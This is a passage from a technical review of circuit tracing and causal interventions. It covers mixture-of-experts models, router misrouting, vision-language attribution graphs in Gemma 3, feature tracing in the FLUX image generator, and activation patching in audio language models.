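The copied output is a sum over experts, so a successful rescue does not show which of them mattered. To find out, the researchers calculate

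$$c_e(x) = y(x) - y_{\setminus e}(x), \qquad \delta_e = c_e(x_{clean}) - c_e(x_{noised})$$

where $y$ is the layer's output and $y_{\setminus e}$ is the same output without expert $e$'s contribution. They add $\delta_e$ to the layer's output in the corrupted run. Routing stays fixed, so no replacement expert runs and the other gate weights do not change. If an expert contributes 2.0 to the right answer in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted one, the patch adds the missing 1.5. If an expert ran only in the corrupted run, the patch removes what it added.

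In a layer with 128 experts, an expert picked at random is a weak control because it has usually not run on the token. Its patch is then zero, and almost any helpful expert would do better. The researchers therefore compare the chosen expert with others that ran on the same token in the same layer, and they call the difference in rescue "specificity".

For each model, they collected 256 facts and used 128 of them to pick a layer and an expert. An expert qualified only if it ran on at least 64 of those 128 facts, so the choice could not rest on one lucky case. The results below come from the other 128 facts.

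| Result on 128 held-out facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts that run on each token | 8 of 128 | 2 of 8 |
| Layer and expert chosen | Layer 44, expert 69 | Layer 19, expert 6 |
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Rescue from the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity (95% interval) | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

In Qwen3, expert 69 provides about half of the layer's rescue. It ran on 116 of the 128 held-out facts, and the selection procedure picked it in all 25 repeats with different splits and thresholds. Copying its contribution from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.032, so the contribution carries information about the particular fact. The researchers also compared it with the active expert whose gate weight was closest. Expert 69's advantage was 0.459, but it fell to 0.188 when they scaled both patches to the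 same length, so part of the advantage comes from the size of its contribution.

The noise lowered the preference by about 5.7 logits on average. The whole layer restored only about 16% of that drop, and expert 69 about 8%. The right answer never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 was the most helpful active expert on only 53 of the 115 facts where the researchers could rank the experts.

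The average rescue was above 1 for questions about countries, administrative regions, headquarters and places of work, but close to zero for questions about genres and sports positions. Each group had 12 facts or fewer, but the pattern suggests that the expert may help the model name places more than it helps with facts in general.

In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one. Restoring both experts from the clean run gave a rescue of 0.461, about the same as restoring the whole layer, which is mostly expected because only two experts run. Comparing this pair with other pairs is a better test. It beat randomly drawn pairs by 0.303, but many of those included an expert that was active in neither run, so its patch was zero. Among experts active in at least one run, the clean pair still beat the average alternative by 0.176 on the 70 facts that allowed the comparison. The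 evidence in Mixtral therefore supports a role for the pair but not for the chosen expert alone.

A graph of factual recall could reasonably give expert 69 its own node in Qwen3 and treat the two active experts as one group in Mixtral. The patches cover one layer at the last token and do not show how information about the subject gets there, so neither result describes a whole circuit.

### Is the route a model takes the best one?

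*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (May 2026) tests whole sets of experts. The researchers took four open models' correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they kept the model fixed but replaced the set of experts in one layer with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size in turn. They randomly sampled these sets from the 32 experts with the highest router scores, favoring those with higher scores. For each set, they recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

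They sorted tokens by average probability under the alternative routes. For about 79% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, that average was above 90% and the route made almost no difference. The table covers "fragile" tokens, where the average was 50% or less. All figures are for each model's last expert layer.

| Model | Fragile tokens | Probability with the router's route | Probability with the best route tested | Router's route was the best of 33 |
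|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 6.4% |

If the 33 routes were equally likely to be the best, the router's choice would be the best 3% of the time. Only OLMoE's router exceeds that rate on fragile tokens. In Qwen3, the gap between the router's route and the best one was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 percentage points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle layer.

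These gaps overstate what a better router could gain. The researchers picked the best of 33 routes after seeing the next token, which a router cannot do. Some gap would therefore appear even if the routes differed only by chance. They also note that the token in the solution may have been a lucky choice.

Training gives the router little help in finding better routes. If $C$ is the loss on a token, its derivative with respect to the score of expert $j$ is

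$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} r_j\,\nabla_y C\cdot\big(E_j(x)-y\big) & \text{if } j \in J\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training loss doesn't show whether an expert that did not run would have done better. Neither does the extra penalty that spreads tokens across experts, because it depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on the loss under other routes.

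To test whether a router could learn better choices, the researchers retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. They used roughly 2,000 solved problems per model and rewarded routes that gave the next token a higher probability. On two sets of competition problems, the retrained models were slightly more likely to produce at least one correct answer, for most numbers of attempts. The confidence bands for the original and retrained models separated over part of that range, but they account only for randomness in the models' answers, not for which 90 problems were chosen.

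The new router still chose poorly on fragile tokens. On text written by the original model, it chose the best route 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The two groups of fragile tokens compared here differ slightly. This is some evidence that better routes exist and that a router can find a few of them, but it does not show that a router could close most of the gap.

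In circuit tracing, the route is part of how the model computed its answer, but it may not be the best route. A margin can show that a feature put expert 37 ahead of expert 80, but it isn't evidence that expert 37 was more useful. It would be a mistake to infer from routing alone that an expert stores knowledge about the token's subject, especially when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

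Tests with free routing can mislead for the same reason. Suppressing a feature may make the right answer more likely only because it sends the token to better experts.

### Do routing statistics show which experts matter?

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four general statistics about an expert, including how often the router picks it and its average gate weight, predict its importance on a particular token. Among the experts active on a token in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they removed the one with the highest value of a statistic, then the one with the lowest, and compared the increases in loss. Removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably increase the loss more in any of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer. Each combination used only 200 tokens, so the tests could have missed small differences.

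Redundancy may be one reason. In the tested layers from 0 to 9 of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts in one layer raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to about 9% higher perplexity. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, or about 54% higher perplexity, and most of the increase came from a minority of tokens. An exact edge through an early expert can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of removing that expert.

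Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, used routing records from Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model Command A+ to define six families of 16 experts. They fixed their predictions before blocking any family, and let the router replace the blocked experts with others. Only the Arabic family passed their strictest test. Blocking it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, above the threshold of 0.64 based on random families, and raised the loss on the worst-affected other language by 0.43. Blocking the Spanish, Chinese, mathematics and code families also had larger effects than blocking random ones, but these effects were not reliably confined to each family's own language or subject.

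This experiment may understate specialisation, because each family appears to consist of the same 16 expert numbers blocked in every layer, and expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next. The random control is also weaker than a comparison with other active experts. Blocking 16 random experts out of 128 removes about one of the eight active experts on average, while blocking a family chosen for its use on Arabic probably removes more of them on Arabic text.

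### Forcing tokens onto chosen experts

The opposite test forces an expert to run and checks whether the output changes as the expert's role predicts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) applied this test to the expert paths that Ye and colleagues described. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they made the router select one target expert per layer by adding a constant to that expert's router score.

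Researchers forced colons in Python type annotations onto the expert path that colons in clock times usually take. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% when they forced random experts. In another test, they built a path from Chinese words about religion and forced neutral English prompts onto it. The probability of English religious words was about seven times as high as with a random path, but still only 0.8%, and the generated text barely changed.

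The method changes which experts run and also raises the target expert's gate weight to about 0.96, while an expert that the router ranks first normally has about 0.42. At a target weight of 0.42, the religion path still raised the probability of religious words to 3.5 times its normal level, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The experiment shows that these experts can push the output in the expected direction, but not that they usually determine it.

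In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report stronger control in models they trained themselves. These models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Each expert is rank-1, so it reads one direction of the token's vector and writes one direction back.

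Blocking an expert associated with time words lowered the probability of those words by 34%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Replacing the geographic expert's output direction lowered the probability of place words by 46% and left control prompts unchanged. Steering tokens towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

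Blocking random experts as a control had exactly zero effect, probably because those experts were not running. Comparing experts active on the same token avoids this weakness. By manual inspection, only about 15% of the experts had one clear meaning and about 65% were moderately polysemantic, although the paper calls rank-1 experts monosemantic by construction.

For large models, these results are mainly evidence about neurons, because a rank-1 expert acts roughly like one hidden unit, whereas a routed expert in a large model has hundreds or thousands. The small models were also trained only on Wikipedia text. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that ordinary linear routers allow similar steering, so the effect doesn't depend on their router, but they do not claim that it extends to billion-parameter models or full-size experts.

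### Claims tested by intervention and claims based on correlation

A statistically strong correlation between attention heads doesn't always mean they form a circuit. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looked for groups of heads in OLMoE that become focused on the same prompts, and found a group of 22 among prompts with similar routing. The grouping was clearer than in any of ten random divisions of the prompts. If the heads formed a circuit for those prompts, removing them should have raised the loss there, but it lowered the loss by 0.65 on those prompts and by 1.25 on the others. Four groups found in a similar way in two dense models passed the same test, one of them weakly.

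The table sorts the main claims about circuits in open mixture-of-experts models by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Expert switches cause most of the error when derivatives predict the effect of replacing an expert | Xu and colleagues reran edited models with free and fixed routing | Intervention |
| Expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B contributes to factual recall | Patches compared with other active experts, under fixed routing | Intervention |
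| The experts on a colon's path can set the format of the text that follows | Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto the path | Intervention, with unusually high gate weights |
| One attention head influences expert selection in Qwen1.5-MoE | Li and colleagues suppressed the head | Intervention without a control |
| Expert paths group tokens by meaning | Ye and colleagues compared recorded routes | Correlation |
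| The same few experts handle every subject | Wang, Xu and colleagues compared average gate weights | Correlation |
| Individual experts have narrow roles, such as closing LaTeX brackets | Herbst and colleagues measured what each expert added to a target word, without removing it | Attribution |
| The shared expert outweighs the routed ones in most layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Shabalin and Piotrowski added up influence in neuron graphs | Attribution |

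Most of the interventions target single experts, sets of experts in one layer, or paths imposed by the researchers. Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete attribution graph for a mixture-of-experts model by suppressing an intermediate concept and checking the predicted effects through several expert layers. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues did this kind of test in a dense model by suppressing its Texas features.

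## How does tracing work when the input is an image or a sound?

Tracing has gone further for images than for expert routing. Researchers have drawn attribution graphs for models that process images and tested some intermediate features by intervention, but only in dense models. Most of this work is in three papers from 2026. Two trace Gemma 3 4B as it describes images or answers questions about them, and *DifFRACT* traces a model that generates images from text. Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph over audio tokens, so what researchers know about how models process sound comes from patching, probes and sparse autoencoders.

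### How images and sounds become tokens

Most models rely on a separate encoder network to turn an image into vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the steps in Gemma 3:

1. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. An encoder called SigLIP, with about 417 million parameters, produces one vector for each patch.
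3. The model averages each block of 4 by 4 neighbouring vectors, which leaves 256.
4. A linear projection gives these vectors the same length as the text embeddings, and the model places them among the text tokens of the prompt.

Each image token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. It can also carry information from elsewhere in the picture, because the encoder's attention layers compare all the patches with one another.

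Audio input works similarly. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the two smallest Gemma 4 models have an audio encoder with 305 million parameters. It takes in sound as 40-millisecond chunks, represented by their energy in each frequency band. The chunks pass through two convolution layers that shorten the sequence, then through twelve layers that combine attention and convolution. The encoder sends the resulting vectors to the language model without rounding them to a fixed set of codes.

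Other models do use a fixed set of codes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Swiss research institutions that treat images and sounds as extra vocabulary. The image tokenizer replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens. The audio tokenizer uses 4,096 codes and produces 40 tokens per second. Each code has its own row in the model's embedding table, as a word does, and no encoder runs inside the model.

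Discrete codes should make input nodes easier to label, because the same code appears in many images. Researchers could collect all the patches that share a code and look for a pattern, while a continuous vector will almost never occur twice. The pattern may be unhelpful, though. The Apertus image tokenizer was trained only to reproduce pixels, so a code is more likely to stand for a texture or an edge than for an object. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a mixed design in which a small encoder merges a group of discrete codes into one vector, so an input node in that model would stand for a combination of codes.

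### What changes in the graph

An input node in an image graph has no word attached, so the reader has to work out what its vector represents. An image also adds many more nodes. If a transcoder keeps 48 features per token in each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, a ten-token text prompt has about 16,000 active features, while an image adds about 418,000. Much of this is probably repetition, because neighbouring parts of a sky or a wall look alike.

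Text tokens attend only to earlier tokens, but Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the graph needs edges from later image tokens to earlier ones. Freezing the attention pattern still makes the layer linear.

The graph also leaves out the encoder, so if the model misreads a picture, the graph may not show whether the encoder lost the information or the language model ignored it. Researchers could in principle trace the encoder separately, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to networks of this type. Joining the two graphs would take an extra step, because Gemma 3 averages and projects the encoder's output before passing it to the language model. Both operations are linear, so they should be easy to include. Gemma 4 12B largely avoids the problem because it has no separate encoder.

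A transcoder trained on text has learned to imitate a layer only on the vectors that text produces. Image vectors may lie in directions that were rare or absent in its training, and the error terms would then absorb the difference. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports a severe failure in the opposite direction, with sparse autoencoders trained mainly on captioned images. Replacing a layer's image-token vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions reduced accuracy on visual questions only slightly, but replacing the vectors of all tokens, including text, reduced it almost to chance. The researchers suspect the cause was the gap between simple captioning prompts and the more complex multiple-choice questions in the test.

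*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attaches vision encoders to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models under constraints from the language models' sparse autoencoders, so that existing text features can describe the image vectors. The method only helps people building a new model, because it changes how the model represents images.

### Circuits for pictures in Gemma 3

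*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presented the first attribution graphs for a model that takes both images and text. An October 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, still uses it as its example of multimodal circuit tracing.

Each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B-it, the chat version of the model, has its own transcoder, which keeps the 48 strongest features per token. The dictionaries tested were 32, 64 and 128 times as wide as the residual stream, and a factor of 64 gives 163,840 features per layer. The training data consisted of 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Although there are more images than passages, the passages contain about 295 million tokens and the images only about 55 million. Training took about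 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

To see whether the images helped, Yang and colleagues also trained transcoders on text alone. The transcoders trained on both images and text had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in every layer, with the largest gap in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model combines visual information with meaning in those layers. However, they measured each transcoder on its own kind of data, so the gap may only mean that image vectors are easier to predict. The 256 vectors from one image are probably much more alike than those from 256 consecutive words. Separate errors for image tokens and text tokens would settle the question, but the paper does not report them. Yang and colleagues also did not test the text-only transcoders on images.

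To draw the graphs, they extended the circuit-tracer package to handle images and two-way attention. Drawing a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one GPU, while Hanna and Ameisen needed a minute or two for text prompts in a model more than three times as large.

#### Labelling a feature with part of a picture

Labelling the features takes much longer than drawing the graph. For a feature that is active on image tokens, the researcher has only a list of pictures and token positions instead of passages to read, and needs to know which part of each picture mattered.

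Yang and colleagues estimate this from the encoder's attention. In each of the encoder's last few layers, they pick the heads with the most focused attention patterns and average these into a matrix $\bar A$. They then add the identity matrix, because each vector also carries over its own content, and rescale each row to sum to one, which gives $\tilde A$. Multiplying these matrices across the last $K$ of the encoder's $L$ layers,

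$$R = \tilde A^{(L-K+1)}\,\tilde A^{(L-K+2)}\cdots\tilde A^{(L)}$$

gives a map of how much each image token drew on each region. They display the map as a heat map over the picture.

This is a rough guide because it leaves out the information the heads move and everything the encoder's feed-forward layers do. Yang and colleagues say that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region, and that they could not reliably identify low-level features such as colours and patterns.

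The researchers searched 28,000 images and 10,000 text passages for examples that activated each feature. For a graph with 1,000 features, this took about 20 GPU-hours, some 60 times as long as drawing the graph. When these general examples were not clear enough, they added 20 to 100 pictures related to the traced image, such as 30 photographs of sea otters. The added pictures made the features easier to label, but they also make a label like "sea otter" more likely even for a feature that responds to any wet, furry animal, because many of its strongest examples would now be sea otters.

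People then made the circuits by hand, sorting the features into supernodes and adding up the edges between them. Yang and colleagues argue that human annotation is still more accurate than automated methods. But they do not report whether two people working separately would produce the same circuit, and they acknowledge that relying on human effort makes the quality of the results hard to measure.

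#### What the circuits contain

When the input is a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", general visual features for planets lead to more specific ones and then to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and pictures of it. Features for rockets and space shuttles are also active, although the picture contains neither. A picture of a sea otter activates a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and one for the coastline from California to Japan, where sea otters live.

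Yang and colleagues conclude that the language model keeps visual and verbal information mostly separate until about layer 20, where features that combine the two begin to appear. But when the model was given a picture of an unfinished sum, early layers already contained features for written digits, which they say may mean that simple concepts combine sooner. Other features responded to groups of three objects and to the region around 3 on a chart's axis. The researchers think the model computes the answer partly with visual features, but say they cannot easily tell a feature that does the calculation from one that represents its result.

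The most useful case is an error, in which the model says that a hand with six fingers has five. The graph has a direct path from the image, through features for the look of a hand, to the number 5. It contains no feature for six, and the model's score for "6" is no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The model therefore seems to answer from what hands usually look like instead of counting. The graph does not show whether the image encoder, SigLIP, failed to represent the extra finger or the language model ignored it. Yang and colleagues think the encoder is the more likely cause, since they had found features for counting in other pictures. A probe trained to read the number of fingers from the 256 image vectors would test this more directly.

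#### Swapping Mars for Earth

To test a circuit, Yang and colleagues also traced the planet prompt with a picture of Earth. They then reran the Mars prompt, suppressed its visual Mars features in the middle layers and switched on the visual Earth features from the Earth graph. The later features and the output changed from Mars to Earth.

This resembles the earlier experiment in which suppressing Texas features and activating California ones changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", but it is weaker evidence. The intervention ran on the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, so it shows that the graph describes this replacement model, and the original could respond differently. Yang and colleagues also don't give probabilities or compare the change with the effect of activating equally strong but unrelated features.

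### Grounded and hallucinated answers

In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues traced the same model with more measurements and less labelling in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. Their transcoders have 40,960 features per layer and keep the 64 strongest per token. The team trained them on 200 million tokens of text, then on 300 million tokens from image captions and visual questions. The average FVU is 0.049, compared with 0.078 for a version trained with an $L_1$ penalty. Zhuo and colleagues reported a much higher FVU of 0.27 for a text model, but captions and short questions are a narrower kind of data and may be easier to fit.

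They first tried to find the parts of a picture that led the model to a particular word in a caption. For a word with logit $y$, each image patch gets the score

$$S = \sum_{l,i} f_i^{(l)}\,\big(d_i^{(l)}\cdot\nabla_{h^{(l)}}\,y\big)$$

where $f_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $l$, $d_i^{(l)}$ is its decoder vector and $\nabla_{h^{(l)}}y$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to that layer's feed-forward output. They removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much the word's probability fell. In the examples they show, removing patches chosen with transcoders had a larger effect than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders, and the patches matched the word better.

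This may not reflect better features. If the scores are added over all features, the sum of $f_i d_i$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the layer's output, apart from a constant. One dictionary might split a contribution of 2.0 into 1.5 and 0.5, and another into 1.0 and 1.0, but the patch's total would be 2.0 either way. The transcoders and autoencoders reconstruct the output about equally well (their FVUs are 0.049 and 0.048), so their patch scores should be similar. Any difference must come from the reconstruction errors and the constants. Damianos and colleagues also give examples of the effect rather than an average over many captions.

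As a control, they paired pictures with questions that do not depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-scoring patches then had almost no effect, but the same would be true of any patches, because the picture is irrelevant to the answer. The graphs are better evidence, since they contained very few connections between image tokens and the answer.

The researchers then asked whether the shape of a graph reveals a hallucination. They took 150 of the model's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations, and used GPT-5's annotations to label 50 as correct and 100 as hallucinated. They calculated five statistics for each answer.

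| Statistic | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance in tokens between the ends of a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations (higher means more evenly spread) | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of total activation held by the strongest feature | 0.0502 | 0.0531 |

The last three differences are statistically significant. In hallucinated answers, paths reach less far back in the prompt and activation is slightly more concentrated in a few features. A classifier that used all five statistics had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing, and a balanced accuracy of 60%. The signal is real but too weak to flag individual answers. The distance statistic contributed most to the classifier, but it also depends on the length of the question and the word's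 position in the answer. Damianos and colleagues describe no adjustment for either.

#### Where the two studies differ

| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | People can read the circuits, and the circuits control the output | Paths lead from relevant patches to words, and their shape differs in hallucinations |
| How they interpret features | Experts label and group them | Patch scores and graph statistics, mostly without labels |
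| Intervention | Features swapped between two pictures, in the replacement model | Image patches removed |
| Evidence | A few worked examples | Caption examples and 150 labelled answers |

The studies differ on how readable the features are. Yang and colleagues call theirs approximately monosemantic. Damianos and colleagues conclude that theirs are not monosemantic, after recording which words activated each feature in 10,000 captioned images. Only 4 of their 40,960 features responded to a single token, about half responded to between 21 and 100, and 45 responded to every token in the sample.

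That test is too strict, because it would count a clear dog feature as polysemantic for responding, as it should, to "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "terrier". The 45 features that respond to everything are a more serious concern. Yang and colleagues used dictionaries four times as wide, which may have given them more specific features, but they also chose which features to show. Finding out how much of the disagreement is real would require applying the same test to both sets of transcoders.

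The results on hallucination are loosely compatible. In the six-finger graph, the familiar look of a hand outweighs everything else, and Damianos and colleagues found activation more concentrated in a few features. But the strongest feature's average share differs by only 0.3 percentage points, and one picture of a hand can't show that the mechanism is general. Their interventions remove patches, which tests whether the start of a path matters, but not whether the information takes the route through the layers that the graph shows.

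### Separate streams for images and text

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) has the best-controlled interventions of the three. It traces FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps, four in this case. At 512 by 512 pixels, it has 1,024 positions for image patches and 512 for text tokens.

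In FLUX's first 19 blocks, image and text positions form two streams with separate weights. They exchange information only through joint attention, in which every position can attend to both streams. The next 38 blocks process the two streams together. Mazur and colleagues traced only the first 19 blocks, where each feed-forward layer belongs to one stream and each feature is clearly either a text feature or an image feature.

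#### A transcoder that knows the step

The same layer processes nearly pure noise at the first step and an almost finished picture at the last, so the inputs to its transcoder change a great deal. Mazur and colleagues therefore adjust each input $x$ according to the step $t$ before encoding it:

$$x_{mod} = x\odot\big(1+\mathrm{scale}(t)\big)+\mathrm{shift}(t)$$

The transcoder learns the scale and shift for each entry of the vector, and the rest works as usual. Without this adjustment, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Each of the two streams has its own transcoder in every block from 0 to 15, 32 in total.

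The graph for FLUX was built much like one for a language model, with attention and normalisation frozen and error terms added. FLUX also multiplies each feed-forward output by a set of gates, but these depend only on the denoising step and the prompt, so they are constant within one graph. Because the frozen attention covers both the text and image streams, an edge can run from a text feature to an image feature or the other way.

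A language model's graph ends at the next token, but an image has no single output to explain, so each graph in *DifFRACT* explains one feature at one position and one step, such as a feature for a cat's eyes. Computing a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes and about 40 minutes on one GPU. When the target is an image feature, the median graph has about 10,000 nodes. Mazur and colleagues reduce the number of nodes roughly tenfold by merging those that represent the same feature at different positions.

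Image features are harder to explain than text features. In the pruned graphs, features account for 84% of a text target's pre-activation but only 46% of an image target's. Error terms, which include what the procedure left out to save time, account for another 30% of an image target's pre-activation.

#### From the prompt to the picture

Mazur and colleagues drew graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. At the first step, 89.9% of the attribution came from the text stream. By the last step, this had fallen to 5.4%, and the share of edges that crossed between streams had fallen from 14.9% to 2.0%. Earlier research had found that diffusion models rely on the prompt mainly at the start, when the image is almost all noise. The graphs also show where in the network the change happens.

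The results of an intervention were consistent with the graphs. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

#### Correcting a white stop sign

When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. The graph of an image feature for red shows why. Text features tied to the words "stop sign" raise the red feature more than features for "white" lower it. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of the text features that raised it.

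Suppressing four features could work better than suppressing one, regardless of which features they are, so the experiment compared several ways of choosing the other three. It used 8 prompts with 30 random seeds each, and an annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
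| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the red feature suppressed | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Taken from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features did better on colour than features that are often active together with the red one, but the difference of 5.4 percentage points is not statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often. This comparison, which the Gemma studies lack, suggests that the graph improves modestly on simple correlation. The result was similar in two other image generators, where an AI model judged the pictures. In FLUX.1[dev], the graph's features fixed the colour in 81.9% of the pictures that had been wrong, compared with 62.7% for features that are often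 active together.

Graphs can also reveal features that inhibit other features. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has strong negative edges to cat features. Reversing this feature never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features did so only once. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures, even with weaker suppression of the dog features.

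These interventions multiply activations by factors as extreme as −80, compared with the −4 or 10 typical for language models. Pushing a model this far outside its normal range can cause effects that have little to do with how it usually works. The researchers browsed about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and pursued those that suggested something testable, so the success rates do not show how often a graph leads to a useful hypothesis. An intervention's effects also pass through the 38 later blocks, which the graphs leave out.

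### What researchers know about sound

Wei and Dunbar (2026) come closest to tracing an audio circuit in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, which they describe as the first circuit study of modern speech models. They studied HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, which turn speech into vectors but do not generate text. By removing weights and connections that a task did not need, they found very small subnetworks that often classified speech at least as well as the full model. These circuits show which parts of the network are sufficient for a task, but they have no features that a person could label. A subnetwork that outperforms the full model also may not be the one the full model uses.

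Most causal evidence on models that combine sound and text comes from activation patching. *Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open models respond when the sound and the text disagree. The models have 7 to 30 billion parameters and include the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. In one example, a recording contains a continuous alarm, the prompt states that the sound is not constant, and the model must answer whether the sound is constant.

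The models answered correctly 97.9% of the time when the text agreed with the recording, but only 18.0% of the time when it conflicted. Removing only the false sentence raised accuracy to 76.6%, so in most cases the models had the information from the recording but followed the text instead.

Gao and colleagues then took cases that the model answered correctly without the false sentence but incorrectly with it. In each case, they copied the residual vector at the prompt's last token from the first run into the second. This restored the right answer in 81% of cases, ranging from 50% for questions about a speaker's emotion to 98% for general questions about sounds. In Qwen3-Omni, it restored the right answer in 85% of cases. Patching the audio tokens or the question tokens never restored the right answer.

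The result for the audio tokens is less informative than it looks, because the recording comes before the false sentence in the example prompt. If tokens attend only to earlier ones, the vectors at the audio positions are identical in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. A patch at the last token is bound to succeed in the final layers, because the model computes its answer from that vector. The depth at which the patch starts to work is more informative. It started to work in the middle to late layers, which suggests that the false sentence overrides the recording only when the model is computing its answer.

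Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, asked at what depth information from a recording reaches the text. They replaced the recording with silence, then restored the original vectors at text tokens and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{patched}-P_{silence}}{P_{clean}-P_{silence}}$$

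If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the recording, 0.3 with silence and 0.75 after patching, then patching restores 0.45 of the 0.6 difference, a recovery of 0.75. In two Qwen audio models, recovery stayed near zero until the last third of the layers and then rose sharply. In the DeSTA models it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it peaked earlier. The last token had the strongest effect in all of these models. A transcoder graph for the Qwen models should therefore have few useful edges from sound to text in its early layers, while one for Voxtral should have many.

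Two narrower studies also find that the last token matters most late in the model. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) uses a version of Qwen2.5-Omni fine-tuned to say when a sound occurs. In the early and middle layers, patching the words that name the sound shifted the predicted start time. Patching the last token had a strong effect only in the final layers. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) patches information about tone of voice in a Qwen model, and finds almost no effect in the first layer but a clear effect at the last token in layer 26. Replacing the vectors of all tokens at that layer sometimes shifted the answer in the opposite direction, so patching too much at once can mislead.

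If the last token gets the answer from the audio tokens through attention, an attribution graph would show which audio features contributed. Because attention is frozen, the graph would not show why the model attended to those tokens or why it favored the false sentence. A researcher would also have to label the audio features, and the main evidence on whether that is possible comes from sparse autoencoders.

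*AR&D* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the layers of an audio language model, finds the clips that activate each feature most and least, and names the feature by summarising captions of the strongest clips. *AudioSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models that process audio, and *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to compressed speech to try to change a speaker's apparent age, gender or accent.

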